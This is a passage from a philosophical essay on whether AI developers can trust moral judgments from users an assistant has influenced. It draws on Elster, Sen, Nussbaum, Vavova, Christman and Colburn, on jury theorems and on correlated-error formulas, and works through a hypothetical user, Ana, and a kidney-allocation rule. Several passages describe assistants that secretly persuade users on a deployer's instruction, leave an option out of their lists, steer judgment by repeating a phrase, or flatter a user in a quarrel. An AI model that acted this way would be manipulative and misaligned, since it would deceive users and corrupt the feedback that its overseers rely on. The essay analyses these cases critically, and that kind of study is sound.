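Elster thinks manipulation also undermines a preference, but for a different reason. If others have conditioned a person to stop wanting something, her wants are not fully autonomous, so satisfying all of them does not make her free. This argument depends on an account of autonomous wants, which Elster admits he cannot provide.

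### Deprivation and flourishing

Elster's argument about the fox doesn't depend on the fox being hungry, and would apply just as well to someone who had given up hope of owning a yacht. Sen, by contrast, was concerned with people who have too little. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, by the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns, quotes his observation that a person who is ill-fed, unsheltered and sick can still rank high in happiness if she has learned to "take pleasure in small mercies". Suppose one person wants three things and gets them all, while another wants ten and gets eight. If we judge them by the share of wants fulfilled, the person with three things is better off.

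Sen argued that deprivation lowers what people ask for, so their requests and contentment are poor measures of how well they are doing. He proposed looking instead at their capabilities, meaning what they are really able to do and be. In their introduction to *Utilitarianism and beyond*, Sen and Williams add that something can be valuable even if nobody desires it. For example, people under a severely oppressive regime may lack the courage or experience to desire freedom.

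The philosopher Martha Nussbaum drew up a list of capabilities that she thinks everyone should have. For her, a preference is adaptive when injustice, oppression, ignorance or unreflective habit causes a person not to want something on the list. She therefore considers what a person wants as well as how the preference came about, whereas Elster looked only at how it came about.

The philosopher Serene Khader developed this approach into a definition with three conditions. A preference is adaptive if it is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing, she formed it under conditions that did not support her flourishing, and we do not think she would have formed it under conditions that did. Suppose a woman grew up in a village with no school for girls and says she does not want an education. On Khader's definition, her preference is adaptive if the lack of schooling harms her basic flourishing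 and she would probably have wanted an education if one had been available.

Khader also warns that outsiders easily get this wrong, and Robeyns lists the errors Khader has in mind. The woman may want an education but have no money for it, in which case the problem is her circumstances rather than her mind. She may have decided that feeding her children matters more. Or she may be flourishing in ways that a visitor from another culture or class fails to recognise. Khader therefore recommends that anyone who suspects an adaptive preference talk with the people concerned and look for a way forward with them. A developer who discounted ratings without talking to the raters would be skipping this step.

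Evidence is mixed on how common such preferences are. Robeyns cites Tania Burchardt's analysis of a survey that followed British people born in 1970. It found that among 16-year-olds able to stay in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced whether they chose to. David Clark reviewed evidence from development studies and found only limited support for the claim that poor people adapt their wants to their circumstances.

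Robeyns points out that adaptation can also distort a democratic procedure. A group that society has taught to expect little may draw up its own list of important capabilities and leave off things its members could have. The same could happen when a developer asks the public to help write a model's rules. People who have only known assistants that store every conversation might not think to ask for one that doesn't. Their judgment would have adapted to existing products, much as Sen describes, although the deprivation would be far milder than hunger.

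Khader's definition is harder to apply to Ana's judgment about kidneys. The definition concerns what is good for the person who has the preference, and Ana may never need a kidney. If the rule is bad for anyone, it is bad for patients who used to drink. One could extend the test to discount judgments that endanger other people's basic flourishing, but someone would then have to decide whether the kidney rule endangers it unjustly, and a developer who could already decide that would have little need to ask Ana.

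### Whether adaptation is the problem

Philosophers who distrust adaptive preferences disagree about what is wrong with them. In *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, Dorsey (2018) argues that when an adaptive preference is problematic, some other moral or practical consideration explains why, rather than the adaptation itself.

Two cases support this objection. If the woman in the village would have been better off with an education, her lack of interest in one is bad for her. It would be just as bad for her if schools had been open to her all along and she had picked up her indifference from a novel. In the second case, a runner injures her knee, can no longer run and takes up swimming. A year later she prefers swimming to running. Her preference has adapted to the options she has, and nothing seems wrong with it. So being adaptive is neither necessary nor sufficient for a preference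 to be bad for someone.

The runner's case is common. People settle in towns they can afford and marry people willing to marry them, and most stop longing for the alternatives. Someone who never adapted would be unhappy and no freer. Bruckner therefore holds, in *In defense of adaptive preferences*, that many preferences other philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational.

In *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2020), Eftekhari accepts that only some adaptive preferences are problematic, but argues that those share a distinctive mistake. Suppose someone is choosing between a fuel-efficient car and one with an elegant interior, and she cares more about efficiency because she has a long commute. If the efficient car becomes unavailable, she has a good reason to buy the other one, but no reason to think that efficiency matters less than she thought, because her commute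 hasn't changed. Similarly, the runner can reasonably give up running, but she makes the fox's mistake if she concludes that running was always a waste of time.

This reply separates sensible adaptation from sour grapes, but it may not refute Dorsey's argument. The car buyer would make much the same mistake if she stopped caring about fuel efficiency because the salesman was charming. The fault in both cases may be that people change their values for reasons unrelated to those values, and the unavailability of an option is only one such reason.

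Elster's argument offers a better reply, because it doesn't require the fox's preference to be defective. Suppose a careless driver caused the runner's injury. Her love of swimming may be sensible, but the driver could hardly cite it as proof that he did no harm. Her friends can still rely on it when they buy her a birthday present. The problem with the driver's appeal is that it uses her preference to justify the event that produced it.

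Dorsey could accept this argument, since it doesn't depend on adaptation. The driver's excuse would be no better if he had hypnotised her into loving swimming. But this makes the argument more useful for AI, where influence often takes forms other than adaptation.

The argument still needs a limit, because good influences also produce approval. A music teacher helps to form the taste by which her pupils later judge her lessons, and their praise is not worthless for that reason. How much it shows depends on whether they would have praised bad lessons too. Statisticians express this as a likelihood ratio:

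P(approval if the lessons are good) / P(approval if the lessons are bad)

Suppose 90% of pupils come to approve of good lessons and 30% come to approve of bad ones. Approval is then three times as likely when the lessons are good, so one pupil's approval triples the odds that they are. If 90% come to approve of whatever lessons they get, approval is equally likely either way and is no evidence of quality. The fox would have called the grapes sour however sweet they were, so his opinion is no evidence of how they taste.

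### How far the analogy holds

This part of the argument applies to AI. The model helped lead Ana to pick the answer that defends the kidney rule, and might have led her to pick the opposite one just as easily. The developer may still take her choice as a sign that the model is right to defend the rule. Lyu and colleagues found that a deontological and a utilitarian version of the same model each strengthened the tendency that matched its principles, by similar amounts. If each version's users then rated its answers, both versions would probably receive higher ratings than before the conversations, and the increase could not show which version reasons better.

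Ruan (2026) makes a similar point about markets in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*. An AI system can become very good at satisfying wants that it helped create, so people's choices are not always independent evidence of what is good for them.

In the fable, the fox's indifference comes entirely from his exclusion, but a model's influence is usually partial. In the earlier example, where people moved from 4 to 5.33, the argument gives a reason to discount the movement but not the original 4. The argument would also be weaker if Ana had talked only with a rival company's assistant, because the developer would not then be citing its own model's effects. It would regain some force if the two companies had trained their models on similar judgments.

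Influence can also lead people away from a model's position. Elster calls preferences "counteradaptive" when people form them against their options, as when someone wants a fruit because it is forbidden. A person might likewise turn against the kidney rule because a machine had recommended it. If she would have rejected any rule the machine recommended, the developer learns no more from her disapproval than from automatic approval.

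Other features of adaptation often have no counterpart in AI influence. Persuasion need not remove any options and may even reveal one that a person had overlooked. Participants in the experiment by Teng and colleagues could still give any rating on the scale. They also did not have to give up hope of something they wanted, so they did not face the frustration that drives the fox's change of mind.

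Flattery is closer to sour grapes in this respect, because it can relieve discomfort. When the chatbot in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues treated a user's side of a quarrel as reasonable, she may have been glad to hear it. But she could still apologise, so she wasn't adjusting to a lost option. If she came to remember the quarrel in a way that suited her, Elster would call this wishful thinking or rationalisation. He separates these from adaptation because they change how a person sees her situation rather than how she evaluates it. A man who misses a promotion is rationalising if he tells himself his superiors fear his ability, and adapting if he decides the job was never worth having.

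Applied to the four versions of Ana's case, Elster's distinctions give the following result.

| Version | What changed her judgment | Did the options she saw narrow? | Closest category in Elster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument | A reason that she can state and assess | No | Learning |
| Hidden persuasion | A deployer's plan to move her | Not necessarily | Manipulation |
| Repetition | Phrases that became familiar | No | None |
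| Missing option | Lists that left out one kind of rule | Yes | Adaptation |

It is hard to say whether repetition counts as adaptation. Like adaptation, it influences Ana without her awareness, and Elster does mention habituation when he describes adaptive change. But he means getting used to a situation, such as life in the countryside, and repeating the phrase "responsible recipients" to Ana doesn't make any option unavailable to her.

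Only the missing option counts as adaptation, and even this case needs a further detail to fit Elster's account exactly. Every list contradicted Ana's original view, and she might have found it uncomfortable to hold a view that apparently no hospital could follow. If she came to see the missing rule as unfair in order to escape this discomfort, she is in the fox's position. If she just forgot the rule, her case is closer to ignorance. Either way, Eftekhari's point about the cars applies. The lack of a suitable rule would be a reason to choose among the remaining ones, but not to think the missing rule unfair. And hospitals could in fact have adopted the missing rule, since the assistant had only left it out of its answer. One could test for adaptation by showing Ana the rule and seeing whether her original view returns. If someone had planned the omission to change her mind, her case would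 also involve manipulation.

Hidden persuasion can work without taking any option away, so anything wrong with it presumably lies in the deployer's plan or in Ana's ignorance of it. To discount her judgment on that ground, a developer needs an account of when influence undermines autonomy, which Elster could not supply. The arguments from deprivation also need separate support. Talking with an assistant does not make most people poorer or less free, and Teng and colleagues found that a chatbot could make people's moral standards stricter as well as more lenient. Sen's and Nussbaum's concerns apply where people have come to expect too little from life or from AI systems, but someone has to show that this has happened.

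The circularity Elster found in the fox's case can arise without missing options or deprivation. If people would have come to agree with a model whether or not it was right, a developer cannot use their agreement to show that it is right. The developer can still give their judgments weight for some other reason. The careless driver cannot cite the runner's love of swimming in his own defence, but he would be foolish to compensate her with running shoes, because she now prefers swimming. Anyone who wants to do something for her has to take that preference into account. Whether Ana's judgment about kidneys keeps a similar claim depends on why a developer should consult her.

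## Why anyone's moral judgment should count in training

The runner's friends can buy her swimming goggles without settling whether swimming is better than running. Her preference is a taste, and it gives them a reason whether or not anyone else shares it. Ana's judgment that a kidney allocation rule may take past drinking into account is more than a taste, because she is disagreeing with people who think such a rule is unjust. She could be wrong, and would probably admit it.

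A developer might train a model on Ana's judgment for either of two reasons. One is that her judgment may be evidence of what is right, like a witness's testimony, because someone who has thought about kidneys, illness and fairness may have noticed something that matters. The other is that she may be entitled to a say, much as a voter is. The model will answer questions from patients, relatives and hospital managers, and people who have to live with a rule can claim a part in choosing it, even if an expert would choose better.

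*Jury Theorems*, by Dietrich and Spiekermann, draws a similar distinction in political philosophy between an epistemic conception of democracy, which is concerned with whether decisions are correct, and a purely procedural one. In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) similarly sort the values a developer might aim for into what is morally right, what people prefer, and what a procedure such as a referendum produces. They suggest that the correct aim may depend on the system. An assistant that can affect only its owner may follow her preferences, but a system that could shape humanity's future should not depend on one person's whims. For cases in between, they think it natural to combine the preferences of the people with a stake.

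A developer can treat moral judgments as evidence without believing in moral facts that are independent of what anyone thinks. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, describes a view on which a person has a reason to do something if her judgment that she has one would survive in reflective equilibrium, the state in which her judgments fit together after reflection. On this view, her current judgment can still be mistaken. Judgments fail to be evidence only on a cruder view, on which whatever people currently approve of is right. Dale and Saad point out that arguments from origins do not work against etiquette, because people's attitudes settle what etiquette requires. If an assistant persuaded everyone to eat peas with a spoon, that would become good manners, but it is harder to believe that a company could make it fair to refuse someone a kidney by persuading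 everyone that it was.

### Beliefs with irrelevant causes

Dale and Saad adapt an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. You have lost your justification for the belief, because the pill would have produced it whether or not it was true, but you have not learned that it is false. Philosophers call this kind of argument a debunking argument. *When and Why People Deem Explanations “Debunking”* gives the general form, following the philosopher Guy Kahane: if we learn that some process would have led us to believe a claim regardless of whether it is true, we should abandon the belief.

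The phrase "regardless of whether it is true" is awkward to apply to morality, because it is hard to imagine the kidney rule being unjust while everything else about the world stays the same. We can instead ask what the process depended on. In the hidden-persuasion version of Ana's case, the assistant argued for the rule because a deployer had told it to, and would have argued against it if told to, so the process did not depend on whether the rule is fair.

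Ordinary circumstances, such as where someone studied, can influence what they believe. In 1961, the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction between statements true by their meaning alone and other statements, while those from Harvard tended to reject it. Both groups knew the same arguments. This disturbed Cohen, because having gone to Oxford is no reason to think the distinction is sound.

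In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) uses his case to ask when such a discovery should change a person's mind. It sometimes should, but not always, because upbringing and schooling have influenced nearly everything people believe. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that a person with good reasons for a belief may count it as luck that her background inclined her towards it. Vavova objects that someone could then dismiss the news that a hypnotist had planted the belief.

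White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, separates the causes of a belief from the grounds for it and shows that one thing can be both. For example, remembering that Tom's baby is called Owen causes someone to think the baby is a boy, and is also evidence that he is. An assistant's argument can also both cause a judgment and support it, but the repeated phrase "responsible recipients" only explains why Ana made her judgment.

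White also suspects that worries like Cohen's come down to disagreement, and that Cohen ought to be troubled by the fact that intelligent people at Harvard think, or would think, otherwise. Vavova replies that if a dictator has brainwashed a whole population, the lack of dissent is not reassuring. Likewise, if all the users of a widely used assistant came to share a view, its developer could not take their agreement as a sign that nothing had gone wrong.

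Vavova's own answer starts from an imaginary experiment. A participant watches a short video, reads some data on pet therapy for elderly patients and leaves convinced that it works. She then gets an email saying that half the participants saw a video with hidden cues that primed them to read the data in a particular way, and that everyone in that half came to believe what the cues suggested. The researchers can't tell her which group she was in. She can't reassure herself by recalling how convincing the data were, because they would have seemed just as convincing if the cues had worked on her. Vavova concludes that people should lose confidence in a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief itself or on the arguments that led them to it.

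A stricter principle would require people to lose confidence unless they could show independently that they are reliable. Vavova rejects it because nobody can check all her beliefs without relying on some of them, so the principle leads to a very general scepticism. Under the stricter principle, Ana would have to doubt her judgment until she could prove that the assistant had not misled her. Under Vavova's, the fact that an assistant changed her mind isn't enough reason for her to doubt it. She would need to discover something like the deployer's instruction or a rule that the assistant had left out.

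The participants in the experiments by Lyu and colleagues are in a similar position to Cohen, because they met either the deontological or the utilitarian model by chance. Unless a participant has an independent reason to trust the model she met more than the other, she has some reason to doubt the view she reached. Yarandi's *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors* describes "gray cases", in which learning about an irrelevant cause of a belief gives a person grounds for worry but doesn't justify giving up the belief. It can still give her a reason to address the worry, which here would mean talking to the other model.

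How well reflection can correct an influence depends on how far the influence has spread. Street argues that natural selection has thoroughly shaped human values. If selection has nothing to do with moral truth, she says, relying on it to lead us to true values would be like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. She argues that reflection would not fix this, because it tests some value judgments against others, and if most of them are mistaken, the judgments we test with are unreliable too. Street finds it far-fetched that most of our value judgments are mistaken, and she uses this as an argument against moral truths that hold independently of our attitudes.

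Ana is better placed than that, because she can compare her judgment about drinkers, which the assistant has influenced, with her views on smokers or climbers who fall, which it may not have shaped. She would gradually lose this advantage if she used the assistant for everything, and perhaps sooner if its influence spreads to topics she never discussed with it. Lyu and colleagues found some signs that this can happen.

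Street's realist opponent can also claim that evolution did track moral truth. A developer could more plausibly make a similar claim about an assistant, since people's moral judgments went into its training and some of them were presumably right. But then the support comes from those earlier judgments, and treating Ana's agreement as additional support would count them twice.

Debunking a judgment also does not support its opposite. Dale and Saad stress that a successful debunking argument lowers confidence in a view but does not prove the view wrong. If Ana's new judgment turns out to be worthless as evidence, her old one gains no support, and it had causes of its own.

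### Counting judges who share an assistant

Developers collect thousands of moral judgments, and the usual reason for trusting large numbers of them depends on independence. Condorcet's jury theorem, as stated in Estlund's *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, applies when people choose between two answers, each person is right more than half the time, and their chances of being right are independent. As the group grows, the chance that its majority is right approaches certainty. If each person is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%.

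When errors are correlated, a group is worth less than its size. Suppose n people rate the kidney rule on a scale. Each person's error has variance v (the average of its square, if errors centre on zero), and any two people's errors have correlation r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The variance of the error in their average is then:

v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

For independent people, it would be v divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent people who would be as informative as the group:

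n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 1,000 people and r = 0.1, the denominator is 1 + 99.9, so n_eff is 9.9. The group provides about as much information as 10 independent people.

| People asked | r = 0 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 3.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 10 | 3.3 |

n_eff never exceeds 1/r, however many people the developer asks. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, modelled sources with dependent errors and found more generally that a set of them is equivalent to a smaller number of independent sources.

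A small shared influence is enough to produce a correlation of 0.1 between people's errors. Suppose each person's error has a private part, with a standard deviation of 3 points, and a part that everyone has picked up from the same assistant, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The variances are 9 and 1, so the shared part makes up a tenth of the total and r is 0.1. Averaging over 1,000 people shrinks the private part to about 0.1 points but does not shrink the shared part. A larger survey therefore gives the developer a more precise measurement of the truth plus the assistant's error. If the developer then compares the assistant with that average, the two will agree more closely than they should because both contain the same error, so agreement between a model and judges it has influenced is weak confirmation of the model.

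Researchers have measured such correlations in panels of AI models that grade text, where they can compare the grades with reference answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a mean error correlation of 0.39 among nine models, which makes the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. A second estimate, made to check the formula's assumption that the judges are interchangeable, gave 2.16. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds a lower correlation, 0.206, among ten models, but even a unanimous vote counted as only about 3.5 independent judges. Treating the votes as independent understated the variance of the average vote by a factor of almost three.

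Variety helps to some extent. In *SynthAVE* (2026), AI judges from the same model family had a correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.34 for judges from different families, and 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent ones. The panel still outperformed each of its judges. If people behaved similarly, it would matter whether they all used one assistant. Suppose 1,000 people divide equally among ten assistants, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group and none between groups. Each group of 100 is worth about 9.2 independent people, for a total of about 92, compared with about 10 if everyone used the same assistant. The gain would be smaller if assistants from different companies share errors, as the AI judges did.

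The correlation that a shared assistant produces among people's judgments could be much lower than the correlation among AI judges, but it adds to what already existed. People who grew up with the same religion or newspapers already shared errors, so a survey of 1,000 people was never worth 1,000 independent opinions. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) proves that a large group can still reach the correct answer under a suitable voting rule, provided that the average covariance between voters (how much their errors vary together) becomes small as the group grows. If people share errors mainly with their families, that condition can hold, because any two people in a large population are probably unrelated. An assistant that everyone uses is worse because each new person it influences shares its errors with all the others.

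### Influence that improves judgment

A defender of AI influence can reply that accuracy matters as well as independence, and that people who have heard a good argument may judge more accurately. Estlund also argues that common influences, such as opinion leaders, do not easily settle whether people's judgments are independent. If a whole society had overlooked what it is like to be dependent on alcohol, an assistant that explained it could make each person's judgment more accurate and remove an error they all shared.

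The reply is correct but incomplete, because people can become better judges by following an assistant and still be less useful for checking it. Suppose people are right 60% of the time on their own and the assistant is right 90% of the time. Someone who always follows the assistant improves from 60% to 90%. But the majority view of 1,000 such people is also right only 90% of the time, while the majority of 1,000 people who judge independently, each right 60% of the time, would almost never be wrong. More importantly, the followers agree with the assistant in the 10% of cases where it is mistaken, so their agreement cannot help a developer find those cases.

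People who follow the assistant only sometimes can still correct it. Suppose each person adopts its answer with probability q and otherwise relies on her own independent judgment, which is right with probability 0.6. When the assistant is wrong, the share of people who are right is 0.6 × (1 − q), which is more than half only if q is below one sixth. If q is higher, the majority of a large group will usually be wrong whenever the assistant is. The models in the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues persuaded far more than a sixth of the people who had disagreed with them. Ordinary assistants may have much less effect, but one sixth is still a low limit.

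As with the music teacher's pupils, the value of people's agreement as evidence depends on whether they would have noticed a bad argument. If Ana looked for objections to the argument about avoidable illness, and would have rejected it had she found a serious one, her acceptance is some evidence that the argument is good, even though the assistant supplied it. A thousand people who examined it this way would share its premises but might each look for a different flaw, so their errors would be less correlated than their shared source suggests. But a developer who sees only their choices can't tell whether any of them examined the argument.

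### Disrespect and the developer's interest

Suppose a developer gives Ana's judgment less weight on grounds like these. She has told the developer what she thinks is fair, and the developer has treated it as a by-product of software. Terlazzo (2016), in *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully*, reports that critics often make this complaint about adaptive preferences, arguing that using the concept at all disrespects the people it is applied to. The complaint is stronger for AI-influenced judgments, because everyone's judgments have outside causes. If Ana's neighbour had learned to accept the kidney rule from a radio host, the developer would still give his judgment full weight.

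The burden would also fall unevenly. If 200 people in a group of 1,000 are heavy users and the developer halves the weight of their judgments, their share of the total falls from 20% to about 11%. Some of them may use the assistant heavily because they have no doctor or lawyer to ask, and they would lose influence over the model they depend on most.

The developer also has an interest in the result. Suppose users come to think that assistants should keep fewer records of conversations. A company that would rather keep the records could attribute this view to the influence of a competitor's assistant and discount it. Taking every judgment at face value can serve the company just as well, if its own assistant has taught people to like what the company sells. Vavova's principle concerns a person's doubts about her own beliefs, but its requirement of independent reasons suits this situation too.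 A developer who thinks influence has led Ana astray needs a reason other than her disagreement with the developer.

In a related case, Dale and Saad suggest that a collective decision might exclude people's preferences if debunked beliefs about in-groups and out-groups had thoroughly shaped them. They add that debunking can also undermine an exclusion. For example, excluding digital minds from such a decision would lose its justification if people did so only because of a bias that once helped their ancestors cooperate. A developer's reasons for discounting heavy users are open to the same scrutiny.

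Philosophers who use the concept of adaptive preference have answers to the charge of disrespect. Khader advises talking with the people concerned, which may show that the suspicion was wrong. Terlazzo's account of autonomy sets requirements for the options a person has, not for what she chooses, so the criticism is directed at her circumstances. In the version of Ana's case where an option was missing, the fault would lie in the assistant's lists, and a person who saw a full list could still accept the kidney rule autonomously. These answers help a developer who goes back to Ana, shows her the missing rule and asks again much more than one who never contacts her and just multiplies her rating by a half.

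The independence formula is easier to defend against the charge because it doesn't single anyone out. If two witnesses heard a story from the same barman, a court can treat their testimony as one source without insulting either of them. Likewise, a developer who treats 1,000 correlated judgments as about 10 doesn't have to claim that Ana is mistaken or reasons badly.

Leaving influence uncorrected can also take away people's say. Suppose 480 people in a group of 1,000 accept the kidney rule and 520 reject it. A deployer then has an assistant secretly promote the rule, and one in ten of those who rejected it change their minds. Now 532 people accept it, a majority. Everyone still has an equal vote, but the deployer has decided the result. People who never used the assistant have lost too, since they have to live with a rule that would otherwise have failed.

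This reply would go too far if it condemned every attempt to change people's minds. Candidates and charities try to persuade people openly, and their opponents can answer them. The deployer's campaign is different because the people it influenced did not know that anyone was campaigning. The reply is therefore a stronger reason to intervene against hidden influence than to discount whatever people learned from a machine.

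### Where the two grounds diverge

A fact about a judgment can weaken it as evidence without weakening the person's claim to a say, and sometimes it strengthens that claim. For example, a patient who used to drink and now needs a kidney has a personal stake in the rule for allocating kidneys. His stake is a reason to be cautious about his judgment as evidence, although he may also know things about addiction that others don't. His stake is also the best reason to let him take part in the decision.

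| Whose judgment | Weight as evidence | Claim to a say |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 users of one assistant (r = 0.1) | About that of 10 independent people | That of 1,000 people |
| A former drinker who needs a kidney | Uncertain, because he knows more and has a stake | Especially strong |
| A transplant surgeon in a country that the rule will never affect | Possibly high | Little or none |
| Ana, persuaded by an argument she has tested | Some, because she might have rejected it | Full |
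| Ana, after months of repeated phrases | Little, because repetition could have made either rule seem natural | Full, though she may want to think again |

A developer can respect both grounds by using the same judgments in different ways. When checking whether the model is right about kidneys, the developer has reason to look for people whose errors are independent of the model's, and to give little weight to agreement among its regular users. But those users should count like anyone else when the developer is choosing a rule for a question on which reasonable people differ. Neither use guarantees that a judgment will prevail, since a person with a say can be outvoted, and Dale and Saad allow for moral limits on what a procedure may produce, whatever the group prefers.

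Ordinary preference training gives each of Ana's choices a single weight for both purposes. If developers lower that weight because her evidence is poor, they also reduce her say. If they keep it because she has a right to be heard, the poor evidence influences the model.

Ana's case is hardest for the second ground when the persuasion is hidden. Her judgment is almost worthless as evidence of what is fair, since the assistant would have argued the other way on request. She is still entitled to a say, but counting this judgment may give the deployer an extra vote rather than give Ana hers. Discarding it leaves her with no vote, even though she sincerely holds the view and would protest at losing it. To choose, a developer has to know whether the judgment is still Ana's own.

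## Tests based on autonomy

Whether a judgment is a person's own is a question about her autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes autonomy as governing oneself by considerations and desires that are not simply imposed from outside. An autonomy-based test accepts or discounts a judgment according to how the person came to hold it and whether she governed that process.

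Such a test can apply to one judgment at a time. A smoker who cannot quit may govern the rest of his life well. The encyclopedia also distinguishes basic autonomy, which most adults have and which supports their equal political standing, from an ideal of autonomy that few people reach. So if a developer finds that Ana's judgment about kidneys is not her own, the developer has reason to set that answer aside or ask her again, but not to stop consulting her.

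### Approving of one's own attitudes

The best-known account starts from the fact that people have attitudes towards their own attitudes. For example, someone may want a cigarette but wish he did not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's view, a person acts autonomously when she wholeheartedly wants to be moved by the desire she acts on. Frankfurt wrote about desires, but the condition also applies to judgments. Ana's judgment is her own if, on reflection, she wholeheartedly approves of holding it and wants it to guide her choices.

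Ana would probably meet this condition in all four versions of her case. She doesn't know about the deployer's instruction or the missing rule, and the repeated phrases have made the kidney rule seem natural, so she has no reason to disown her view. The condition excludes only judgments that a person regrets, for example when someone notices that she blames poor drinkers more than rich ones and wishes she didn't.

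The meaning of approval is also unclear. If approving of an attitude only means acknowledging it as part of oneself, people can approve of an addiction. If it means thinking well of the attitude, people disapprove of much that is plainly theirs, such as a bad temper.

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin required more than approval, and Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy*, states his account as two conditions: the person identifies with her beliefs, desires and values after critical reflection, and no influence has made that identification alien to her. The second condition, which Dworkin called procedural independence, is meant to separate influences that subvert people's critical faculties, such as hypnosis, from those that improve them. Hidden persuasion probably fails this condition, because the deployer chose what Ana read for its effect on her. Dworkin admitted that he had no general account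 of which influences subvert reflection, so it is unclear whether repetition and the missing option fail it too.

### The history of a judgment

Suppose two people hold the same views with the same conviction, but one formed them at university and the other in a cult. If only one of them is autonomous, the difference must lie in the past. The philosopher John Christman started from Frankfurt's and Dworkin's accounts and, as Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, explains, added the process by which a person acquired her beliefs and desires. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the conditions that Christman set out. In simpler words, they are:

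1. The person did not resist the development of the desire when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention.
2. Her lack of resistance did not come from anything that inhibits self-reflection.
3. Her reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Christman's (1991) minimal rationality condition in *Autonomy and Personal History* requires only that a person's beliefs do not obviously contradict each other and that her preferences are not circular. He rejects a stricter condition that there be objectively good reasons for her desire, regardless of what she knows or wants, because this would disconnect autonomy from the decisions real people make.

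The argument version passes this test, since Ana knew the assistant was giving her an argument and had no objection. In the hidden-persuasion version, she would probably have resisted if she had known of the instruction. In the missing-option version, she would probably have asked about the rule that the lists left out. The repetition version is harder to judge, because someone who notices that an assistant keeps saying "responsible recipients" might object, or she might not mind, since everyone has favourite phrases.

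Christman at first left open whether his model applied to beliefs. In his reply to Mele, *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), he hopes that it covers values, character traits and many other psychological states, which would presumably include moral judgments. He also concedes two problems. First, accidents can affect a hypothetical test. Ana, for instance, might have resisted only because she had just read about a scandal at an AI company. Second, a person may feel differently about a trait than about its history. Someone can love being able to play the piano but hate how he was taught. Ana could likewise resent the deployer's scheme and still be glad of what she learned from it.

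### Influence that has to stay hidden

Colburn defines autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living in accordance with that decision. To decide for oneself, a person must be disposed to endorse their values if they reflect on them, but they need not actually do so. A geneticist who could have been a concert pianist may never have compared the two careers, but her work can still express a decision that curing cancer is worthwhile. Deciding for oneself also requires independence, and Colburn identifies one kind of influence that destroys it.

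He calls an influence covert if it explains a person's commitment only while she is unaware of it. Suppose a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, and the audience leaves wanting some. They will say that ice cream is delicious. They couldn't recognize that they want it only because of the frames and still want it for that reason. A cause isn't covert just because someone is unaware of it. Ana's judgment therefore fails the test if its real explanation could no longer explain it once she learned of it.

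The missing-option version clearly fails. Ana thinks it unfair to ignore drinking because she believes she has seen all the rules, and that explanation would no longer hold if she knew about the omission. Hidden persuasion is less clear-cut. If the assistant gave her true and relevant facts that would have convinced her anyway, the influence was not covert, even though the instruction was secret. But the warning in Orchinik and Rand's experiments roughly halved the change, which suggests that some of this kind of influence depends on people not expecting it. Repetition probably fails, because having heard a phrase many times is not a reason Ana could give for thinking a rule fair.

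Bruckner (2011) argues in *Colburn on Covert Influences* that Colburn has not shown that anything is wrong with preferences that arise in this way. He suspects that part of Colburn's discussion relies on an ambiguity between causal reasons, which explain how a preference came about, and justificatory reasons, which support it. The frames may have caused the wish for ice cream, but the taste of ice cream is still a good reason to buy some. Bruckner adds that the cause of acquiring a preference can differ from the cause of keeping it. A hidden campaign might lead Ana to accept the kidney rule, and an argument she later hears from a doctor might keep her convinced.

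Colburn responded in a referee report on an earlier version of Bruckner's article. Bruckner also finds signs that Colburn is sympathetic to adding a repudiation condition. Under this condition, a covertly formed preference would presumably be defective only if the person would reject it on learning its origin. Colburn could also reply that he is concerned with who made the decision, and that a preference implanted by a hypnotist can be excellent without being the person's own choice. This reply seems right, and it limits what the test can do. A covert origin gives a developer a reason to doubt that a judgment is Ana's own, but she may still have good grounds for it.

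Under Bruckner's own test, a preference passes if the person approves of it on reflection, and he now specifies that she must reflect on both its content and the process that formed it. The test adds knowledge of the process to Frankfurt's condition, and unlike Christman's, it depends on what Ana would say now rather than what she would have done then. In the argument version, she would approve of both content and process. After hidden persuasion, she would probably object to the process, and it is uncertain whether the preference passes if she still approves of the content. For the other two versions, a developer would have to tell Ana what happened and ask whether she approves.

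### Options and control

Terlazzo requires that a person have adequate options. The missing-option version fails this requirement if the assistant was Ana's main source on the subject, but passes if her newspaper had described the other rule. The repetition version passes, and the hidden-persuasion version also passes because a deployer can manipulate someone who has every option available to her. A developer who needs to detect manipulation must therefore add to the requirement.

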